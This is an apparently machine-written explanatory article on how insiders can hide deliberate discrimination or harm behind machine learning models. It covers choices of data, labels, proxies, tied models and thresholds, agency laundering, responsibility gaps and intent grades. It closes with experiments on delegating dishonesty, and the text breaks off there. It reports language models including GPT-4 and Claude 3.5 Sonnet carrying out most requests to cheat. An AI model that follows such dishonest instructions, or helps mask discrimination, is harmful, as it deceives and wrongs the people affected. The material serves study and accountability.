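# Hiding deliberate harm behind machine learning models

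## How a person's intent can enter a machine learning model

A machine learning model is a computer program that derives a rule from examples, whereas older programs followed rules a programmer wrote. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to rank and judge people. Those who build or run a model make many choices. Someone who wants to cause harm can do so through these choices and then present the harm as the model's finding, a mistake, or a neutral result of the data.

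Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on personal loans, and an employee with authority over the model wants the company to refuse creditworthy applicants from one racial group. Refusing them openly would be illegal, so the employee wants the model to produce refusals that colleagues, regulators and applicants will attribute to the data. Using models to assess borrowers is ordinary. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes financial institutions that predict creditworthiness from credit reports, financial statements and transaction histories, or from rent and utility payments when an applicant has no credit score.

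The person in the example is an insider: someone with legitimate power over a model's data, design, training or use, from a junior engineer to a chief executive. The insider wants plausible deniability, which means that an innocent explanation of the act remains credible to those who would judge it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses "bias" for an unintended or potentially harmful property of data. More broadly, the word means any systematic tilt in a model's results against some people, whatever the cause. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger known to whoever planted the backdoor. Sabotage means deliberately making a model, or work done with it, fail or perform worse, and it need not single out any group.

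### The choices behind a credit model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that a case like the lender's involves two algorithms. The "screener" takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction. The "trainer" produces the screener from past cases. Once people have chosen what goes into the trainer, it produces the screener more or less mechanically. A person's intent therefore has to enter through those choices or through how the company uses the predictions.

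The lender first collects data in a table where each row is a past borrower and the columns record what the lender knew at the time and how the loan turned out. Someone decides which years, branches and products to include. If one group has few rows, the model will usually predict less well for its members, and the result can be worse if those rows come from unusual members. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that hires the least productive minority applicants for a time to give minority workers a bad track record. A model trained on those hires would predict low productivity for minority applicants even if the wider population showed no difference. An insider who picked an unrepresentative stretch of loans could say that the other records were incomplete or in an old format, and that might well be true. Honest lenders can also have unrepresentative data, because they learn whether people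 repay only if they lent to them.

Labelling means attaching to each past case the answer that the model should learn to give. Some labels are facts, such as a missed payment, while others are opinions, such as an underwriter's grade. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer who trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it seldom picks women. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the fault lies in the ratings. A lender that used its underwriters' old grades as labels could easily defend itself by saying that it relied on its own experts.

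Intent can also enter through the choice of target, the quantity that the model predicts. A lender looking for good borrowers has to pick something measurable, such as repayment in full or profit per loan, and different targets favour different people. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a data-entry firm could measure its workers by the data they enter or by their hours at the desk. Measuring hours may count against women who have more responsibilities at home, but the firm could still argue that an unused computer is a wasted resource. If one target produces a wider gap between groups than another, a builder who wants the wider gap can choose that target and cite a business reason.

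Inputs are the facts about an applicant that the model may use. Leaving race off the list does not keep it out of the model, because another input can serve as a proxy, an apparently neutral input or target that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A proxy can look innocent, as in the dispute over Earnest Operations, a student lender that scored refinancing applicants partly on the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default associated with a particular college. The rate came from the US Department of Education and is an obvious thing for a lender to look at. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that closed the state's investigation, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to be disadvantaged by it. Earnest dropped the input in September 2017 and denies breaking the law.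 Its scorecard at the time was simple, with variables and weights that people had picked by hand, but an innocent-looking input can also be a proxy in a model that learns its own weights.

A person can also act on a harmful intent by leaving data out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of an employer that records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there. Strong students from poor schools then look like everyone else from those schools. Collecting more data costs money, which is reason enough for most companies not to do it.

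Training is the step in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the past cases. The data largely determine which inputs count and by how much, so people do less at this step than outsiders tend to suppose, but they still have some freedom. Neural networks and several other kinds of model start from random values, which affect the final model. Two training runs on the same data can therefore reach the same overall accuracy but disagree about particular applicants. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when many models are equally accurate for one task but treat individuals or groups differently. If someone asks why a lender has one of these models rather than another, it is a complete and ordinary answer that the training run happened to produce it. A builder can also train a model badly on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a screener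 that hurts some groups while only poorly approximating its stated target. Honest projects can also produce poorly trained models when they run out of time or computing budget.

The lender must now select one of several candidate models. Suresh and Guttag describe the usual routine, in which builders compare the candidates on validation data held back from training, choose the best by some measure of performance, and only then check it on unused test data. The builders also have to choose the measure, and overall accuracy can favor a different model than the share of good borrowers wrongly refused. When candidates tie, the routine does not determine which to take. An insider who saw that one of the tied models refused more people from the unwanted group could choose that one and truthfully report that no other candidate was more accurate. This is probably the hardest of the innocent reasons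 to fault, because it is true.

The model typically outputs a number, such as an 8 per cent chance of default, and a person must set the decision threshold, where a yes becomes a no. Tightening the threshold means refusing everyone whose score falls between the old value and the new one, and that range may include many members of one group. A lender can justify almost any threshold by citing worry about losses. Lenders also add fixed rules around the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that, until June 2023, the lender Earnest automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence), before anyone had assessed their ability to repay. A company might defend such a rule by saying that it is hard to collect from borrowers who leave the country.

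Some companies also use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to requests in ordinary language. A lender might use one to summarise applications or draft letters. Much of the design then consists of written instructions that the company supplies with each case and that applicants normally never see. An instruction to treat irregular employment as a warning sign can seem prudent, yet change many summaries and the decisions based on them. In May 2025 GAO found that financial institutions were making more limited use of generative AI, which includes language models, than of other machine learning, and were generally using it to help their own staff.

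People can still exercise discretion after a model is deployed. Earnest's written policy required senior approval for any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, by the Massachusetts Attorney General's account, underwriters could override the model on approvals and price until 2018, with no set way of recording that they had done so. When employees declined an applicant by hand, they chose the reason from a drop-down menu, and if the real reason was missing, they chose another. An employee could have used either gap because of a grudge or just because they were tired.

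Updating a model reopens all the earlier choices, and it can also carry old decisions into the new model. The state alleged that Earnest built its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Consistency with past decisions is a normal aim for a lender, but it also means that the people who shaped the old decisions shape the new ones, possibly after they have left the company.

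### Unintended, tolerated and sought

Identical refusals can have different causes, and sometimes nobody intended the harm. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She had too few pictures of women, and the detector improves when she adds more. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas recounts a warning by the researcher Kate Crawford about Street Bump, an app that let Boston residents' phones report potholes automatically. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones, so they would send fewer reports. If the city had used the app's reports to decide which roads to repair, those districts would have got worse roads without any official intending it.

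In other cases, someone foresees the harm and tolerates it. For example, a manager learns that a model rejects good applicants from one group but leaves it running because fixing it would be slow or expensive. Real disputes are often borderline. Massachusetts alleged that the student loan lender Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects, and that its compliance officer never received the written certifications that company policy required for new lending criteria. The state also alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair or deceptive, which covers both knowing about a problem and failing to look for it. It did not allege that Earnest planned to exclude anyone because of race. The state announced a settlement in July 2025 under the title *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Earnest paid the $2.5 million and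 admitted nothing, and the settlement did not establish whether it had known about a problem or failed to look for one.

The insider in the lender example seeks the harm. If a colleague offered a new model that was just as accurate, cost nothing to install and no longer refused the good applicants, the insider would look for a reason to decline it. The manager who put up with the harm would probably accept it, and the engineer with the smile detector would be delighted by an equivalent replacement. Courts draw finer distinctions between states of mind, but even this rough division shows that the refusals alone cannot establish which one was behind them, because all three people could have produced the same list of rejected applicants.

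### From Croll's warning to "money laundering for bias"

Alistair Croll, who chaired a series of industry conferences on big data, warned in August 2012, before the current generation of models, that someone might use data in this way on purpose. *Big data is our generation's civil rights issue* (Croll, 2012) begins with redlining, in which bank managers restricted the loans that residents of certain areas could get, and which Congress moved against in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. It then discusses a blog post by the dating site OkCupid that listed words one racial group used and others seldom did. Croll argued that anyone could reverse this analysis and guess a person's race from their tastes. A company that collected listening habits to suggest songs could use them to infer race, and use the inference to deny a loan.

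Barocas read this as a new way to commit an old wrong, since the discrimination that Croll feared was conscious and already illegal. Data mining made the law harder to enforce. Enforcement had relied on keeping information about race away from decision-makers or barring them from considering it openly, and inferring race defeats both methods. On this reading, data mining is a tool that "enables and masks" deliberate discrimination, and the prejudice belongs to the person who decides to guess at race and act on the guess. Barocas distinguished this from complaints about faulty data and about accurate predictions that deepen inequality, although commentators were calling all of them discrimination. Later writers use "masking" to mean deliberately using a model to discriminate while hiding the intent.

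The best-known phrase on this subject, that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias", comes from Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs a small online business called Pinboard. He used it in *The Moral Economy of Tech*, a talk he gave to social scientists in June 2016 and published on his website, Idle Words. He was describing an industry-wide evasion, which is closer to tolerating harm than to seeking it, though people often quote the line as if it described a plot. He argued that programmers wanted control without responsibility. Critics could accuse them of manipulating ordinary algorithms for their own benefit, so in his account they turned to a technique that let them disclaim responsibility and made the status quo look inevitable.

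Three years later, in May 2019, he gave the phrase a more specific meaning when he testified on data privacy before the Senate Banking Committee. He applied it to lenders who dislike the limits on discrimination, and Senator Sherrod Brown asked him to explain. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 116-120*, records his answer. Suppose he wanted to lend only to women in their thirties who had no child and were not going to have one. The law would stop him from doing so directly. But if he were clever enough to train a model to identify those women without looking at any protected category, he could evade the rule without appearing to have done anything wrong.

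This is nearly the same as the lender example and, like Croll's example, it was hypothetical. The one actual credit decision Croll cited was by American Express, which cut a customer's limit because other people who shopped at the same places had repaid badly. That case shows a company judging someone by association, but it doesn't show a hidden racial motive. Both men established that the manoeuvre was possible, but neither offered evidence of how often anyone had tried it.

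Money launderers mix illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business so that it all looks clean. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that people can similarly obscure their responsibility for an outcome by acting through a process, another person or a machine, so that others cannot demand an account from them. They call this agency laundering.

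## What agency laundering is and what it is not

Rubel and colleagues begin their account with three kinds of responsibility, which they illustrate with a story borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks her ship. She has role responsibility because a captain's job includes anticipating and avoiding hazards. She has causal responsibility because no proper explanation of the wreck could leave out her drinking. She has capacity responsibility if she acted deliberately and had access to the relevant facts, but she might lack it if she drank because of extreme clinical anxiety. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only when all three are present.

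The role does not require a job title, since everyone has general duties, such as handling heavy machinery carefully. Access to the facts includes what a person could reasonably have found out, so a company cannot escape responsibility just by choosing not to look.

Being responsible means owing other people an account. They may ask a captain what she was thinking, and she should be able to explain her reasons and intentions in terms they can understand. People can resent or admire a captain, but it would be odd to resent an autopilot. Rubel and colleagues argue that agency laundering is wrong because it stops others from demanding this account from the person who owes it.

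### The chair and her committee

In the main example, which is invented, a university department chair and several colleagues want to get rid of phlogiston studies, named after a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. She has the authority to cut the courses and reassign the teachers herself, but the phlogiston scholars would be furious. So she hands curriculum decisions to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she says the committee made the decision.

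Rubel and colleagues build their definition from this case. A person or organisation launders its agency when five conditions hold together:

1. It is morally responsible for some domain, such as a curriculum.
2. It ensures that something else (a process, a person or another organisation) has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. It ascribes morally relevant qualities to what this other thing does, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
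4. By doing so, it obscures how far it caused the result itself.
5. Because of that, it fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

The chair meets the first condition because her post puts her in charge of the curriculum. She meets the second because she set up the committee, and the courses would have continued without its work, so her answer to the scholars is true but incomplete. She meets the third because a committee suggests people who weigh the evidence and might surprise her. She meets the fourth because her colleagues then see the committee's decision and not hers. She meets the fifth because, if they ask her for reasons, she can explain why she delegated the decision but not disclose that she was really engineering a result.

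The chair wronged her colleagues by misleading them about the process. They could not ask for her real reasons because they did not know she was hiding any. She wronged them whether or not phlogiston studies deserved to survive, and even if she served the department well.

In a variation called "Democratic Chair", the chair also wants to abolish the subject, and she knows that any full committee would do so because the subject has so few supporters. But she delegates the decision because she believes in governing the department democratically. The first three conditions hold, and the fourth plausibly does too, since the committee may obscure her part in getting the subject reviewed. The fifth fails because the only act she has to explain is setting up the committee, and she can explain that truthfully.

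Both chairs want the same result, foresee it and could defend themselves in the same words. They differ mainly in why they delegated. They also differ outwardly, because the first chair picked members for their views, while the second would have got her result from any full committee.

### Facebook, Uber, Houston and Loomis

Rubel and colleagues then test the definition on four real cases. The fifth condition, an adequate account, matters most in all of them.

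In 2017, reporters from the news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement and found an openly antisemitic category with more than 2,200 members. The software had generated the category from users' profiles. The system indicated that this audience was too small and suggested adding others, such as "Second Amendment", which refers to the US constitutional right to bear arms. Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. It later said that algorithms had created the categories, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote that Facebook "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

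Rubel and colleagues think this was no doubt true, but they still call it laundering. Facebook presented the categories as useful to advertisers and let people buy ads targeted at them without human review, which saved labour. When this went wrong, Facebook directed attention to the algorithm. They think Facebook should have told the public why it built a system that ran with so little supervision.

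Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) revised the argument for a book. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, they consider the objection that perhaps no developer at Facebook intended to discriminate. They answer that the company's responsibility does not reduce to any one developer's, and that an organisation running a complex system has to try to imagine the harm it could do. So Facebook could launder its agency even if no one there wished to help antisemites.

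Rubel and colleagues compare two similar practices at the ride-hailing company Uber and judge them differently. In one, the app might tell a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50, or offer her the next ride before the current one ends. Critics call this manipulative. But Uber told the *New York Times* that it used these methods to encourage driving, so it obscured nothing, and Rubel and colleagues find that the fourth and fifth conditions are not met. They say their answer might change if the app were so addictive that drivers' choices no longer counted as their own.

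Uber also prompted drivers to work when it expected surge pricing, the higher fares it charges when passengers outnumber drivers. A driver might follow a prompt to Times Square on New Year's Eve and find ordinary fares, partly because other drivers had come too. The prompt looked like a forecast about the outside world, but Uber had designed the fare system and was using the forecast to move drivers around. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues conclude that this obscured Uber's role, and that "the market" was not an adequate explanation for a driver whom Uber had sent there. The two cases show that laundering is a separate fault from manipulation.

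The third case is a public school district in Houston, which began a project in 2012 to fire its least effective teachers. It rated them with EVAAS, a proprietary system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. In the first three years, the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers it had rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district also told them it could not correct one teacher's data without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be very costly and might change other teachers' reports.

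When teachers sued, the district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that a pupil's progress differs from a teacher's contribution to it. They cite a 2014 statement from the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on the scores that go into such systems. The district praised what EVAAS measured and so obscured its own decision to fire teachers over results they did little to produce. It met the fifth condition because it told those teachers they were ineffective, which was probably not an accurate account. The argument doesn't require the district to have known the account was inaccurate, since officials who sincerely trusted EVAAS would have given the same faulty reason.

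The last case is a sentencing decision in Wisconsin that they judge not to be laundering. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. A risk assessment tool called COMPAS classed him as high risk, and he received a sentence in the maximum range. The judge mentioned the scores, even though the developer, Northpointe, had made clear that it did not design COMPAS for sentencing. But the judge also relied on conduct Loomis had admitted and on his behavior under earlier supervision. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because these independent factors supported it. It barred trial courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

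Rubel and colleagues argue that the fifth condition is not met here because the trial court had to justify the sentence with its own reasons. If the judge had merely written that he agreed with COMPAS, he would have laundered his agency. They admit that he may have been confabulating and that the score may have influenced him more than he realised. This weakens the case as an example of good practice, since a judge could satisfy the higher court's rule by reciting independent factors as a formula, even if they weren't the real reasons for the sentence.

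### Other ways that responsibility goes missing

Masking can be part of agency laundering, but either can occur without the other. Facebook's case, for example, involved no hidden wish to discriminate. An employee who secretly skews a model and never vouches for it is masking, but may not meet the third condition for laundering. Ceglowski's "money laundering for bias" is one form of agency laundering. A model trained on records from over-policed Black neighbourhoods may be mathematically neutral, and so seem neutral overall to people who never examine the records. Rubel and colleagues point out that people can also launder wrongs other than bias, and can do so through a committee as well as a computer.

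Sometimes there may be no one to hold responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) illustrated the ordinary rule for machines with a candle. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. Matthias argued that people lose this control over machines that learn, because the machines change their own rules while they operate. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Matthias used "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over what a machine does to take responsibility for it.

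The argument applies better to some systems than to others. The lift keeps learning after it is installed, but a lender can finish training and testing a credit model before it affects any applicant. Matthias also conceded in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Selling them that way is a different act from the lift leaving an executive on the 34th floor, and the manufacturer fully controls the sale.

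Rubel and colleagues make the same point with another of his examples, a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery and then runs into a child. Suppose the manufacturer sold the robot without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the gallop, but the manufacturer can still explain why it did not test the robot more thoroughly. If it instead says that the learning process was opaque and that it could not have anticipated the injury, it obscures its own part in what happened. A company can thus launder its agency by invoking a responsibility gap.

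This seems right as long as the company has something else to answer for. A manufacturer that tested the robot thoroughly, warned buyers and truthfully said that it had not foreseen the gallop would be accounting for its actions. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist. Their 2021 version also describes "preemptive laundering", in which someone sets up a system expressly to avoid being held to account. It contrasts this with a public agency that replaces arbitrary human judgements with a risk tool and admits the tool's biases. The agency may create a gap, but it does not hide the decision that created it. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody will close the gap without confronting big technology companies, such as Google and Apple, and wealthy people who can afford to break the rules.

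Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes human operators who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure after that is formally the pilot's.

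Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally", and she considers it more than scapegoating because the structure of the system directs blame towards the operator. It becomes agency laundering if an organisation uses the operator to obscure its own role. For example, a lender could give an underwriter a few seconds to review each refusal and then present the underwriter as the decision-maker. The blame would then pass from the company to an employee, and the model would appear faultless.

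In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies writes about "accountability sinks", arrangements in which a formal process replaces human judgement and nobody seems to have decided anything. 250bpm's blog post *Accountability Sinks* gives the example of a couple who quarrel about the dishes and agree to wash them in alternate weeks. One of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other does not feel responsible because it isn't their turn. Neither of them planned this. In the New Books Network interview *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, Davies said that "the system is not conscious and so does not have incentives".

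An accountability sink can therefore work without a launderer, although a launderer could build one or hide behind one that already exists. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* also quotes a rule from Davies's book that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, a clerk who reads out a refusal and cannot reverse it is not accountable for it, but the person who can replace the model is.

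### Three objections

In 2019 Rubel and colleagues denied that "agency laundering" was only a metaphor, or at least said that it was no more metaphorical than "money laundering". By 2021 they accepted that both terms were metaphors and said that a metaphor helps people grasp the idea before following the whole argument. Their better defence of the concept is that the definition's five conditions distinguish between cases, such as Uber's two kinds of prompt, and would do so under any name. The comparison with money can mislead, because a money launderer starts with illegal cash, whereas the department chair was entitled to make her decision.

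A more serious objection is that the definition relies on duties that people dispute. Facebook laundered its agency only if it was responsible for how its advertising system helped racists find an audience, and someone might see it as a mere conduit for the choices of users and advertisers. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook already restricted some advertising and enforced community standards, and so acted as if it had such responsibilities. They add that a general responsibility for the domain is enough. Their reply helps with the first condition, but the fifth still requires an "adequate" account, and people who disagree about Facebook's duties will disagree about what is adequate. The objection is much weaker in the case of a lender that refuses people because of their race, since hardly anyone disputes the duty not to do that.

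The definition also does not mention an intent to harm anyone, or even to hide anything. Rubel and colleagues say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with it, and leave its moral importance for further work. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston, 2023), a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, describes how inadvertent laundering might happen. Staff who want to help people understand an opaque system talk as if the algorithm had made the decision itself. Those people then find it harder to seek recourse, because the explanation attributes the decision to an algorithm, which cannot be held accountable, instead of to the company.

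This is difficult to reconcile with the example of the two department chairs. Rubel and colleagues clear the second chair because she did not set up her committee as a sham to avoid giving an account. If the chairs differ in their purpose, it is hard to see how anyone could launder by accident. One solution is to judge only whether the explanation was adequate, regardless of why it fell short. Laundering can then be unintentional, but the term covers careless and well-meaning people as well as schemers.

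### The lender's insider

Suppose the lender's insider picks, from several equally accurate models, the one that refuses more creditworthy applicants from the unwanted racial group. The insider has a role through their authority over the model, their choice helps cause the refusals, and they know what the model will do, so the first condition holds. The second holds because the company now decides through the model. The insider tells colleagues that no other candidate was more accurate, which is true and meets the third. Colleagues see a training run and a table of results but not the insider's choice, which meets the fourth. When a regulator asks about the refusals, the insider explains how the model scores people but not why they chose that model, which meets the fifth. The insider has therefore laundered their agency.

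A careless colleague could meet the same five conditions without ever wanting the refusals. The colleague might pick the same model because it is first on the list, notice the refusals months later and tell the regulator that the data produced them. The colleague would also owe an explanation and avoid giving it.

The harm is deliberate only if the insider foresaw the refusals and chose the model at least partly to cause them. It is deliberately hidden behind the model only if the insider also meant the model to conceal that reason. The careless colleague meets neither condition when choosing the model, and only starts hiding later. The department chair meant to hide her reason from the start, but she was entitled to make the decision she hid. A bank manager who openly turned people away because of their race would intend the harm without hiding it.

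A regulator who showed that all five of Rubel and colleagues' conditions were met could therefore establish that the insider owed an explanation and did not give it, but would still need evidence of why the insider chose that model.

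## Degrees of intent and what delegation to machines does to honesty

A regulator who asks why an insider chose a model is asking about the insider's state of mind, which lawyers sort into grades. The best-known grades are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. They come from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. Discrimination cases are mostly civil, and statutes differ in whether they require intent, but the grades are still useful for describing what someone had in mind.

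### From purpose to negligence

A person acts with purpose when they consciously aim to cause the result. The lender's insider does so by picking one of several equally accurate models because it rejects more applicants from an unwanted racial group. The insider acts with purpose even if they aren't confident the plan will work.

A person acts with knowledge when they are practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it. Suppose tests show that a bank's fraud model will freeze the accounts of several hundred honest customers with foreign names next month. A product manager who has read the results and switches the model on to meet a deadline acts with knowledge, even though she could not name any of those customers in advance. But every model makes some mistakes, so she is to blame only if she had no good reason to accept these.

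Recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. For example, an engineer warns a hospital executive that a model for ranking emergency patients hasn't been tested on children and may well underrate how ill they are. The executive installs it on the children's ward to save a month. He doesn't know it will fail, and he hopes it won't.

A negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it. A developer might build a model that scores recorded job interviews and never consider how it handles applicants who stammer, though any careful developer would. The code requires a gross departure from reasonable conduct for both recklessness and negligence.

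Wilful blindness means deliberately not finding out. Suppose a lending director strongly suspects her model rejects applicants because of their race. An analyst offers to compare rejection rates by race, which would take an afternoon, and she tells him not to. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. The director took such a step when she stopped the analyst.

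### A manager who never says "cheat"

Suppose a manager at an online shop gives a model control of prices, offers and refunds, and sets it the goal "maximise profit". She expects it to cheat customers, perhaps by charging them for extras they did not order, but she tells no one.

She is at least reckless, because she knows of a serious risk to her customers and has no good reason for running it. If she is practically certain that the model will cheat, she acts with knowledge. It is harder to decide whether she also acts with purpose. People can do something on purpose without wanting it for its own sake, as a burglar does when he breaks a window to get in, so she may intend the cheating even though she would probably be happy with a model that earned the same money honestly. Her intent depends on how she would react if the model turned out to be honest and profits fell short. If she would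 think her plan had failed and look for a model more likely to cheat, she was relying on the cheating and intended it. If she would accept the lower profit, she only foresaw it.

The vague instruction to "maximise profit" helps her because an honest manager would also write it. It is almost no evidence of purpose, whereas an order to bill customers for things they did not buy would be strong evidence. An investigator would therefore have to show what she expected the model to do. She can say she never imagined it would cheat, which would make her negligent at worst.

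If she is vague and leaves the method to the model, she may also never learn exactly what it does to customers, and she can deliberately avoid finding out.

Real products have goals nearly as broad. One company marketed its rent-setting software as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and the US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 over alleged price-fixing. The slogan does not show whether anyone at the company expected or wanted landlords to break the law.

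### Three ways to instruct a machine

A vague instruction may also make it easier for the manager to think well of herself. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. If a machine can work out the dishonest part by itself, this deterrent weakens and more people can be expected to cheat. The paper, published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments. These had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

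In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States each watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned some people to report the rolls themselves and the others to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

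| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll personally | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

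A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same percentages as the first. About half chose to delegate whichever method was on offer, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people. Dishonest people might have been more likely to delegate in this experiment, but that cannot explain the results of the first, where participants had no choice.

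The researchers had predicted that training examples and goals would reduce honesty, but not that honesty would also fall from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules. Under those rules, a cheating participant had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a six whenever the die showed a one. Vague instructions therefore cannot fully explain the dishonesty, and something about handing over the task seems to matter too.

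The figure for the dial is harder to interpret than the others. Participants counted as honest only if they chose the accuracy end, so anyone who picked one of the seven settings at random had about a 14 per cent chance of being counted as honest, close to the observed share. But the choices weren't random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated to the fullest extent, whereas only a sixth of them would have done so by random choice. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial to refer only to how far the program should prioritise profit.

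The dial is close to the manager's instruction, except that the participants had no honest way to earn more. The program could raise their pay only by misreporting the rolls, so anyone who understood the task and chose maximum profit was asking for false reports and, in the Model Penal Code's terms, acted at least with knowledge. The manager has a better excuse, since a shop can also raise its profits by wasting less stock. People who use a weak excuse may well use a better one, although the experiment did not test this.

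The reason participants cheated more is also uncertain. The researchers asked about guilt, responsibility and other feelings at the end of each study and found no clear pattern in the answers. The self-image explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe it directly.

In a supplementary study, participants gave no instructions but chose an agent after seeing how various people and machines had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, both human and machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An insider choosing among finished models makes a similar choice, because they can pick a model for its record without having to write down what they want from it.

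These findings are about small temptations. The participants were volunteers on a recruitment website, with no employer, career or victim to consider, and they could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the rolls. The researchers point to earlier work in which the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so the results probably apply to some everyday dishonesty. They are much weaker evidence about a person who wants to hurt a particular group. A participant who misreports a roll for a few cents is giving in to an opportunity, while the lender's insider is looking for one. Delegation could lead more people to give in to such opportunities without affecting those who seek them out.

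### Whether the agent goes along with it

Most people now instruct language models in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. For a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. They did not ask the chatbot to cheat more than the human.

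Independent readers judged the same instructions more harshly and classed 40 per cent as dishonest. Most of the difference came from instructions they read as requests to cheat a little. The writers may have understated what they wanted, or the readers may have seen hints the writers didn't intend. A court reading the shop manager's messages would face the same problem.

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, so they lost money by refusing. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time and GPT-4 93 per cent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind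 of agent the instructions meant for the other.

A fourth study used a tax declaration instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare it, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time they wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of the income than human agents, 83 per cent on average against 85 per cent. When told to declare nothing, human agents complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 per cent.

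In the tax study, however, people and GPT-4 were fully honest equally often, declaring the whole income in 35 per cent of these cases. The gap arose because human agents more often declared part of the income, doing so in 39 per cent of their responses, compared with 4 per cent of GPT-4's. A reluctant employee may therefore reduce the harm without refusing outright.

In one set of die-roll tests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

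Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails in the form of short messages meant to discourage cheating. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another was a statement that misreporting the roll was dishonest, and a third read "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the system prompt, the background instructions a company writes that users do not see, or at the end of the user's request.

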